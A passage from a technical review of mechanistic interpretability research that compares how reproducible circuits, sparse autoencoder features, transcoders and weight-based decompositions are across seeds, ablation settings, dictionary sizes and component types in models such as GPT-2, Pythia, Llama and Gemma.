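When an experiment shows that 12 neurons change the answer, those 12 may thus include two or more separate groups that would each have been enough. Where Yavuz found no such pair, there may still be alternatives among the thousands of neurons outside the group. The work is a single-author preprint that tests at most 11 questions per model and counts flips by comparing two logits. Yavuz did not check the disjoint subsets by letting the models write out their answers. Small subsets were checked this way in only one case, the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, and all four of them contained the same two neurons.

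Disjoint subsets were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a small lead is easier to overturn. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a large lead allows more circuits to preserve the answer. A behaviour could therefore have many circuits that are sufficient to produce it but few small groups of parts that can change it, or the reverse, so the two counts measure different kinds of redundancy.

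The experiment also provides some evidence about the linearity assumption. The rescaled sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets, although the neurons' combined effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the unscaled sum. Additivity is therefore a fair approximation for 12 neurons at one position, but it may not be for removing almost all of a network's edges, which is a much larger change.

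### How the settings change the circuit

In a second experiment, Yavuz showed that whether a group of neurons seems to matter can depend on the type of ablation. Qwen3-0.6B chose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, nothing changed, because these neurons have nearly the same values on every question. The model depends on their usual output, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital. A researcher who uses zero ablation might include them in the circuit and assign them a role in recalling "Paris", while one who uses replacement values would leave them out.

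The table shows how much circuits overlap when only one aspect of the search changes. Edge Pruning is another method that trains a switch for each edge. ACDC checks edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output hardly changes without it, and EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients.

| What differs between the searches | Model | Jaccard overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | GPT-2 small, nine test sets | 0.19–0.26 | Chen and colleagues |
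| Seed, Edge Pruning trained to match all output probabilities | GPT-2 small, name task | at least 0.34 | Chen and colleagues |
| Seed, Edge Pruning trained only to choose the right name | GPT-2 small, name task | as low as 0.06 | Chen and colleagues |
| Sampled prompts | Pythia, five sizes | 0.39–0.80 | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| ACDC or EAP-IG, same circuit size | Pythia, five sizes | 0.28–0.60 | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |

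The two rows for Edge Pruning suggest that some of the variation comes from a loose definition of the behaviour. There are more ways to score one name above another than to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues think the higher overlap only looks like stability, because a circuit that matches all the probabilities includes edges unrelated to the task. The overlap could equally mean that fewer circuits fit a more complete description of the behaviour.

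Even a search without random numbers involves arbitrary choices. ACDC has to examine the heads of a layer in some order, although the order has no meaning. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, 174 appeared in all of them.

Two researchers could also disagree about whether the same circuit works because they test it differently. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected components, including connections that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised the accuracy of one set of connections in Pythia-1.4b by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

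*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a 2025 paper by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. If a circuit was found on a few hundred prompts, a different sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites the paper for the finding that gradient-based importance scores vary strongly from input to input. Using more prompts or averaging over repeated searches should reduce the variation that comes from sampling. It need not reduce the effect of a setting such as the choice between zero ablation and replacement values, because the two measure different things at any sample size.

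### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven settings together, again with GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. The settings were the search objective, the kind of ablation, the altered sentences that supply replacement values, the metric for judging a circuit, the threshold on that metric, the wording of the prompts and the seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from published code. One objective crashed whenever Mahale tried it, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit reached the threshold in 8,279 of them, so 7,561 remained for comparison. This too is a single-author preprint with one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

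The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but this mainly reflects differences in size and is weak evidence about whether the searches tend to select different edges. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.1% with one of 10,000. The sizes that Mahale lists imply that 47% of all pairs could not have exceeded 4%, whatever edges they contained.

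Mahale focused more on what an analyst would report. The EU AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit could in principle supply part of that documentation. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. With nine possible statements, they could have differed in at most about 89%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41% of circuits), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28%).

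Much of this again comes from size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the location. When the statement still included how widely the circuit spreads, 27.5% disagreed, and Mahale breaks this figure down by size. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size with at most 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The 27.5% average therefore overstates disagreement for very large circuits and understates it for the smaller ones that people can interpret.

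The circuits still disagreed less often than random circuits of equal size, for which 38.2% of pairs disagreed about the location, compared with the 27.1% above. In the breakdown by size, this advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 edges. Random circuits with 500 or more edges touch nearly every component, so most or all of them lead to the same statement, and agreement at those sizes is not a sign of quality.

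Standardising any one setting would leave most of the disagreement in place. Agreeing on the metric lowered the overall disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, and no other single setting lowered it by more than about three percentage points. Fixing the seed made almost no difference. The metric probably matters most because very different circuits pass under different metrics. Comprehensiveness measures how much damage removing a circuit causes, and nearly every search passed its threshold. It supplied 52% of the circuits in the final comparison, although Mahale had intended each of the four metrics to supply a quarter. Sufficiency, which measures whether the circuit works without the rest of the model, supplied only 12%.

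### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

Mahale also compared the circuits' answers sentence by sentence. Two circuits were both right or both wrong in 60% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.015, hardly above chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

The results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* point the other way. Three searches in Pythia-1.4b for the same frequency band shared only 21–27% of their edges. Yet across the five models, circuits tested on another search's prompts were 99–102% as accurate as on their own prompts. Differences between frequency bands also mattered little for performance. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The edges that appeared in all five did much worse, with only 14% of the full circuit's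 accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. This is another reason not to judge a common core by what survives in every run, as Chen and colleagues did, because if two edges can do the same job, a search may pick either, and a strict intersection can then leave out both.

The studies probably conflict mostly because they include different kinds of circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* selected its thresholds so that circuits would still do the task, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's collection, accuracy rises with circuit size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits perform no better than chance. Removing a few edges can cause damage even if those edges can't do the task alone. Two circuits that perform at chance will be right on different sentences, but this is not evidence about whether working circuits share a mechanism.

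The search methods may add to the difference. Mahale used methods from the same family as EAP-IG, which rank edges by estimated importance. For Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at a size where ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%, probably because a ranking can select important edges that don't connect to each other. That comparison used a copying task, so it does not prove that the same thing happened in Mahale's study, but it is consistent with the low accuracy of the small circuits.

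The two studies also varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the input words and kept one search method and one threshold per model for its main results. Mahale changed the ablation, the objective and the metric as well. Circuits may be interchangeable when only the prompts differ, but not when one researcher looks for edges that cause damage when ablated and another looks for edges that are sufficient for the task. The tasks and models differed too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found broad transfer on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", but it did not test indirect object identification.

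One of Mahale's findings fits this explanation less well. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which are right about 95% of the time. Kappa is unreliable when there are so few errors, but circuits with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. Transfer tests compare average accuracy, so they cannot settle whether the circuits make the same mistakes. A better test would take only Mahale's circuits that do the task, group them by size, and check whether the edges on which they differ are interchangeable.

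The most useful baseline for comparing decompositions is to repeat the same search with new seeds and prompts, keeping only circuits of similar size that do the task equally well. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest a second, stricter baseline. On the name task, two ordinary searches gave circuits with an overlap of 0.185, which indicates how much two researchers would typically differ. Searches that avoided each other's edges gave an overlap of 0.041, which indicates how far apart two sufficient circuits can be. If one could translate a circuit of features into edges between heads and MLPs, and its overlap with a circuit of heads were 0.1, that would be lower than the overlap between two ordinary searches but still within the range possible when the parts stay the same.

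## Does the same method find the same parts twice?

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decompositions all start training from random weights, so a different seed can produce different components. If two runs of the same method find different components, a mismatch between features and weight pieces may have little to do with the difference in method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a large SAE twice, changing only the seed, and found that the two runs shared about 30% of their features.

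### Changing the seed of an SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues found much more agreement among 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, that they trained on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. All the SAEs received the same activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. For each feature of one SAE, the researchers calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%, so two of these SAEs typically had about three quarters of their features in common. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and neither figure holds for SAEs in general.

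Stability also varied widely between features. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

How an SAE enforces sparsity makes a large difference. An SAE with the usual L1 penalty, which applies to the sum of feature activations, can use any number of features on a token, whereas a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

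| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance reconstructed | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But the L1 SAE with 91 active features is clearly more stable than the TopK SAE with 32 and reconstructs almost as well, so part of the trade-off is in sparsity, since the L1 SAE needs nearly three times as many active features. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than L1, but Song and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in their settings, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes*. One suggested reason is that the SAEs had different numbers of features that are never active.

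Which features are unstable matters for a circuit explanation. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often responded to the surface form of the text. Automatically written explanations contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell unstable features from stable ones with 88% accuracy from the explanation alone.

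Unstable features also had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the prediction of the next token.

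A circuit made mostly of stable features should therefore have a good chance of reappearing with a new seed, although these experiments did not include any circuits. The averages could also mislead for a narrow behaviour. A feature that responds only to one rare word ending has almost no effect on the average loss, but it could explain most of how the model completes that ending.

The unstable features lie in a subspace that reappears across seeds. A further test supports this, since a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds. If a circuit contains several features from this subspace, their individual roles may depend on the seed even if their joint effect does not.

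Researchers can also select for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This training moved some features back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions contribute something to the reconstruction.

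### Transcoders and weight pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds for three methods on the same four-layer language model. The table gives the mean max cosine similarity between runs. "Local" training teaches the transcoder to reproduce each MLP's output, while "end-to-end" training only requires the whole model's final predictions to stay the same.

| Components | Similarity between seeds |
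|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, local | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, local | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, end-to-end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end | 0.35 |
| Weight pieces, input vectors | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, output vectors | 0.48 |
| Weight pieces, both vectors together | 0.28 |

The last figure is much better than it looks, because the cosine for a whole piece is a product, as explained earlier, so a pair that scores 0.5 on each side scores only 0.25 overall. The chance level is also lower for whole pieces. Before training, their similarity was only 0.01, compared with about 0.13 for the input and output vectors. All three figures for weight pieces are therefore well above chance, but they are far from showing that two runs find the same pieces. Most of the 150 pieces in the circuit for "The princess lost her crown", for example, would probably have no close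 counterpart in another run.

When each method is repeated, weight pieces recur much less consistently than the parts found by the usual transcoders, but slightly more consistently than those found by transcoders trained end to end. The comparison with end-to-end transcoders is fairer, because the parameter decomposition also trains on the model's final output.

The objective has such a large effect because it determines how much of the network a decomposition has to reproduce. A local objective sets a separate target for every MLP, and the target is the same for every seed. An end-to-end objective constrains only the final predictions, so the intermediate values can vary. Suppose two layers should contribute 3 and 2 to a logit. A local objective trains the first transcoder to contribute 3 and the second to contribute 2, but contributions of 4 and 1 score equally well under an end-to-end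 objective, so two seeds can learn different splits.

Another experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that transcoders with end-to-end training do use this freedom. They trained some transcoders on the original model's activations at every layer, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Under the same condition as in training, the first kind increased the model's loss by as little as 0.18 and the second by as little as 0.32. Under the other condition, the increases were 2.9–3.5 and 1.6–2.2, respectively. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, instead of each copying its own MLP. The weight pieces increased the loss by 0.32–0.42 under both conditions, so their low similarity between seeds probably has some other cause.

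Local training gives more reproducible features, but that doesn't show it is better. A transcoder with a local objective also has to reproduce parts of the MLP's output that don't affect the model's predictions. Some of the features found with both seeds may describe these parts, and those features would not belong in an explanation of the model's behaviour.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the comparison matters. They suggest that neural networks may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they consider it more important for a decomposition to reflect the network's actual computation than to come out the same each time.

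### Larger dictionaries

The researcher chooses the number of components, and changing it can alter the existing components as well as add new ones. A broad feature in a small dictionary may become several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which studies two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector). In an SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to words starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, its closest counterpart responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, because a new feature for "ab" responded to 87% of them. Something similar happened with "ap" and "as". Someone who studied only the larger SAE might describe the counterpart's role as "starts with a, except for most words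 in ab, ap and as", even though the model was the same.

Leask and colleagues (2025) take such changes as evidence against the idea of a correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they argue that features vary with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. If they are right, the number of components in a circuit and, to some extent, their roles depend on a setting that has no correct value.

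Peng and colleagues argue that there may be a correct list after all, and that an SAE finds more of it as it grows. They assume that each vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features out of a very large number:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … , with at most K of the coefficients above zero

They prove that, under further conditions, this list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can reproduce every vector exactly with fewer active features per text, and a dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active ones. One condition is that the texts cover many different combinations of features. The two-number network from earlier, which had two exact explanations, doesn't meet this condition because its four inputs leave out most combinations.

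A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. If pᵢ is the share of texts on which atom i is active, a well-trained dictionary of size m must contain it, at least approximately, whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of p over all atoms rarer than the m-th most common one)

for some constant C. Common features should therefore appear in every sufficiently large SAE, while rare ones may be missing or merged. This would fit the result in GPT-2 that unstable features are less active than stable ones. But the guarantee is fairly weak. If the share of texts falls with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms that must appear grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large is certain to contain only about twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem requires.

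The theory also did reasonably well on real embeddings. In one embedding model, 73% of the feature directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. In the other, 69% did. When Peng and colleagues compared what the features respond to instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist. Considerably more features persisted than one would expect if larger SAEs simply replaced broad features with narrow ones, but about 30% of the directions had no match in at least one larger SAE.

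Broad features can also reappear as an SAE grows. For words starting with "a", the best single feature became less accurate as the SAE grew, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. But Peng and colleagues had also allowed more active features per text in the larger SAEs, 128 instead of 32. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same allowance, the dip disappeared. So this splitting seems to come mainly from too tight a limit on active features, not from the SAE's size. When few features can be active per text, one feature for "starts with ab" uses less of the limit than two for "starts with a" and "has b as its second letter".

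Roles can also change with size because a smaller SAE can merge several meanings into one feature. One feature in the 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the largest SAE, separate features covered most of these meanings. Peng and colleagues treat the features of the largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms, but a larger SAE might divide some of them again.

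### Does splitting affect weight pieces?

Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting by counting how many components of a small decomposition match more than one component of a larger one, where a match is a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output vectors. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% of the features had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the weight pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in a decomposition eight times as large.

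The first figure is consistent with the 70% that Peng and colleagues found, because the same feature can both persist and split. A feature persists if it has at least one match in the larger dictionary, and it counts as split if it has at least two.

The 2.7% is weak evidence on its own, because the test can detect splitting only if components match across runs, and weight pieces rarely do. Even between seeds, their output vectors had an average best match of only 0.48, which is below the threshold for one match, let alone the two needed to detect a split.

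The number of pieces in use is better evidence. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number that were ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (the earlier figure of about 10,000 comes from a somewhat different count). Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active features rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. The published comparison covers one language model, though Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed.

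There is also a theoretical reason for the difference. Suppose part of a weight matrix copies any vector in a plane, which takes two rank-one pieces. A decomposition could try to look sparser by using three pieces, each for one of three common inputs a₁, a₂ and a₃, which have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The three pieces are a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ and a₃a₃ᵀ. On the input a₁, the outputs are:

- first piece only: a₁, which is correct
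- first and second: a₁ − ½a₂, which points in the wrong direction
- all three: 1.5a₁, which is too large

Training penalises the three-piece version because the ablation requirement described earlier also applies when some unnecessary pieces stay on. If training only checked the output with all unnecessary pieces off, the three-piece version would count as a perfect decomposition, with one active piece per input instead of two. Transcoders are trained without this requirement. Their features contribute nothing on tokens where they are inactive, so adding a feature for a narrow set of inputs doesn't interfere with anything else.

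Two runs of a parameter decomposition seem to use about the same number of weight pieces, but mostly different ones. A researcher who only wants to know how many parts a mechanism involves may be better off with this method, but one who wants to assign a role to a particular part still has to check whether it reappears in another run.

### Do roles outlast the features?

A role could recur even if the feature that plays it has a different direction in every run. An explanation could then still hold with a new seed if researchers rewrote it using the new features. This is easier to test in scientific models than in language models, because researchers can measure properties of the scientific models' inputs.

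Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light signals in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. Before the final step, the model summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these vectors four times, each with a different seed. They counted a feature as validated only if it picked out a physical property in new events, and still did so among events that were similar in other respects, such as brightness and number of signals.

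Three roles show how varied the results were:

| Role in the reference SAE | Similar response in | What happened in the other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Active on bright events with little noise | 4 of 4 seeds | Validated in 3 of 4 seeds |
| Active on events with mostly low-quality signals | 3 of 4 seeds | Validated only in the reference seed |
| Active on nearly all events, more so on bright ones | 4 of 4 seeds | Two features shared the role in one seed |

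Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also varied the number of features and the number active at once, and the first role appeared and passed the controls in every dictionary. For the second role, the other seeds had features that responded similarly but did not pass the same tests, so a similar response is not enough to establish that a feature plays the role.

The third role is the most relevant to circuits because the model depends on it. The feature in this role never passed validation as a measure of brightness, but setting it to zero increased the error in the estimated direction by 11–15 degrees. In all four seeds, moving the corresponding activation either up or down from its usual value made the estimate worse. In the seed where two features shared the role, a circuit explanation would need one more component but would describe much the same dependence.

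However, one causal result changed with the seed. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ablated the whole family of features that are more active on events with less noise. In three seeds this had practically no effect on the estimated direction, but in the fourth it shifted the estimate by about 10 degrees, because the family happened to include a feature that the SAE needed for its reconstruction in general. The rule for choosing the family was the same each time, so someone who had trained only the fourth SAE could easily have concluded that the model relies on noise levels to estimate direction.

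These results support the idea that broad roles can persist even when individual features don't, but the search made this result somewhat more likely, because the researchers knew which properties to look for and could choose the best candidate among 1,024 features. The held-out events and controls make lucky matches less likely. Deciding in advance what counts as the same role would be harder in a language model, where the possible roles are open-ended.

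Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make a stronger claim in *PHYSSAE*, but their evidence is weaker. They trained small networks to solve six physical equations, such as the one for how heat spreads, and trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' features was only 0.33–0.37, and just 1–2% of pairs were above 0.7. The average is barely better than chance, because the closest of 512 random directions to a given feature in 128 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.27.

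The SAEs were also not very sparse. They averaged between 77 and 141 active features for a vector of only 128 numbers, so SAEs trained with different seeds could learn quite different features.

Patil and colleagues nevertheless argue that the causal effects of the features are stable. They removed the feature that best matched a physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, and measured what fraction of the equation's domain (the range of positions and times) contained 80% of the resulting change. They report that this fraction varied little between seeds. But they varied the seeds of the physics networks and trained one SAE on each, so the comparison doesn't show how much the effects vary between SAEs trained on the same network. Their main table also gives standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.33 across quantities and seeds, so the effects are not obviously stable.

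More importantly, the fraction measures how concentrated an effect is, not where it occurs. Removing one feature might change the solution only near the left edge, and removing another only near the right edge, but both would score 0.1 if each change covered a tenth of the domain. Showing that a causal location recurs would require comparing maps of the effects across several SAEs trained on the same network.

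### Agreement from a shared starting point

Stability can be misleading evidence that features are real, and the dispute about archetypal SAEs shows one way this can happen. Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed these SAEs to make dictionaries more reproducible. Each feature direction must be a weighted average of representative data points, with a small deviation allowed. The representative points come from K-means, and the dictionary is initialized to them. Fel and colleagues reported that different runs agreed with each other more than runs of ordinary SAEs did.

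Brzozowski and Chung object that the runs were not really different, because they all used the same K-means points and so had identical dictionaries before training began. Ordinary SAEs start from random directions, so any agreement between them has to come from training. To isolate the effect of the shared start, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same one. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched features, so lower values mean more agreement.

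| SAE | Image model | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Starting the runs from the same point, without constraining the features, gave more agreement than the archetypal method did, so the constraint can't have produced the agreement. The runs began at a distance of zero, so training moved them apart, and it moved the archetypal runs further.

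In the opposite test, archetypal SAEs started from different random mixtures of the K-means points. In Pythia-160m, the distance between two runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary SAEs with random starts, it fell to 0.17. So the constraint appears to have slowed convergence, at least over the 50 million tokens of this experiment.

The cosine measure can also exaggerate agreement. If all activations share a large average component, directions close to the data will have roughly the same orientation, even if they represent different things. In Pythia-160m, the average cosine similarity between two different K-means points was 0.36, but it fell to almost 0 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. The figures in the table include this correction.

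Their tests cover one class of images, one layer of one language model, and mostly the default settings of the published code. They have also proposed a different method for making SAEs more stable, so they are not entirely neutral. But their central criticism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If two runs start with the same dictionary, their agreement at the end is not evidence that the agreement came from the data. A shared start may still be useful, for example if several researchers want to work with the same features.

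Agreement between runs with independent starts is more informative, and checking it can reveal problems that automatic explanations don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received plausible automatic explanations, but hardly any were stable across runs.

But a method can also be stable because it has no random element. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary the most, gives the same components every time it runs on the same data, whether or not the network uses them. Changing the data is a harder test. When Peng and colleagues trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of SAE features had a match, compared with at most 15% of PCA components and usually almost none.

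Features that pass such tests may still play no part in the behaviour one wants to explain. The neutrino model's feature for bright events with little noise had a counterpart in all four seeds, but removing it changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated feature.

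## Do different kinds of decomposition tell the same story?

Recent experiments suggest that much of the reported difference in size between feature circuits and neuron circuits came from how researchers compared them. That difference is the basis of a common argument for learned features, which is that a behaviour takes far fewer features than neurons. If a behaviour did take a few dozen features but thousands of neurons, the two circuits could hardly give the same explanation.

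### Circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests the argument on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to choose the right verb form in four kinds of sentence, a task Marks and colleagues had already studied with SAE features. For example, it should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". Only the components changed, while the model, sentences and tests stayed the same. For each kind of component, the researchers ranked the components by their estimated importance on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones as the circuit. They then replaced all the others with their average values and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained on 40 new pairs.

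Earlier comparisons found larger circuits for neurons than for SAE features, partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of neurons. These are coordinates of the residual stream, and nothing in the network distinguishes their axes from any others. Circuits of actual neurons, which lie between the MLP's two matrices, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features depended on how components were ranked. SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits under integrated gradients, which averages a component's gradient over several steps between two activations. The difference disappeared under RelP, which replaces nonlinear operations with linear approximations when it computes the gradient. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then almost perfectly faithful, and ablating only those neurons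 removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form.

The comparison is fair in that only the components differed, but it covers just the circuits' sizes and scores. It doesn't match neurons with features or compare what they do. Two circuits of equal size and faithfulness can still use different routes, as in the constructed network with routes P and Q.

The same paper compares roles in a case study, though less strictly. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted the features into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the case study used an automatic search, which returned 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups. They then scaled the activations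 of one group at a time. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

The two explanations therefore agree on the main steps, from the city to the state to its capital. But they come from different models, so this does not test two decompositions of one network. The researchers also knew the six groups before they chose the neurons, and the explanation does not include the other 234 neurons. The agreement is weaker for individual neurons. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

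### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared components directly within the same models. They examined 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and looked for features that resemble a single neuron. They treated each neuron as two candidates, one for each sign, because a neuron's activation in these models is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with a neuron's input direction and its decoder vector has the same with that neuron's output direction.

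In the later layers of four Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, with higher shares in larger models. They accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations because they were active much more often than other features. In the last third of the layers, they made up about 38% of the circuit nodes for one transcoder and at least 40% for all the others, compared with at most a third in early layers. So a large part of a transcoder circuit in the later layers is a neuron circuit whose nodes have been relabeled.

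But the copies are not exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active on about a third as many tokens as its neuron. When neurons were ranked by activity, the median rank of the matching neuron was 12 for the most active feature on a token, but about 250 for the 32nd most active feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the top 64–256 neurons per layer in their neuron circuits, and estimate that such a circuit contains a given feature's neuron only about half the time. Two explanations can therefore share many components and still include different ones on a particular prompt.

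As we have seen, transcoder features also vary with the seed, so some of the disagreement between neurons and features could be disagreement among transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features in the dictionary | Features found with both seeds | Share of these that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
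| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Most of the reproducible features are therefore neuron features, except in the largest dictionary. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features reappeared with the other seed, compared with 9% of the rest. If two researchers train transcoders on the same layer, their explanations are most likely to agree on the neuron features, which they could have found without training a transcoder.

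This does not prove that neurons are the right components. An MLP computes its output from its neurons, so anything that learns to imitate the MLP can easily find them. The result also depends heavily on initialisation. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised the encoder vectors at the directions of neurons, 92% of the features ended up with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Both starts led to the same loss, but training was faster from the neuron directions. The training objective therefore doesn't seem to favour either dictionary, even though far more features in the first resemble neurons.

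### Where the roles agree and where they differ

For arithmetic, neurons and features give much the same explanation, agreeing on the components, the circuit and the roles. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at three published transcoders for this model and found neuron features for these neurons. The features responded to similar combinations of numbers and were the only ones with strong effects on the answer. Ablating their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

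In another example, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Its circuit contains three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to red and to several unrelated things. The transcoder features at the same place mix two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. An explanation using neurons would need three components, each labeled "red, among other things". Features make the explanation easier to understand because they can be labeled simply "red". But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

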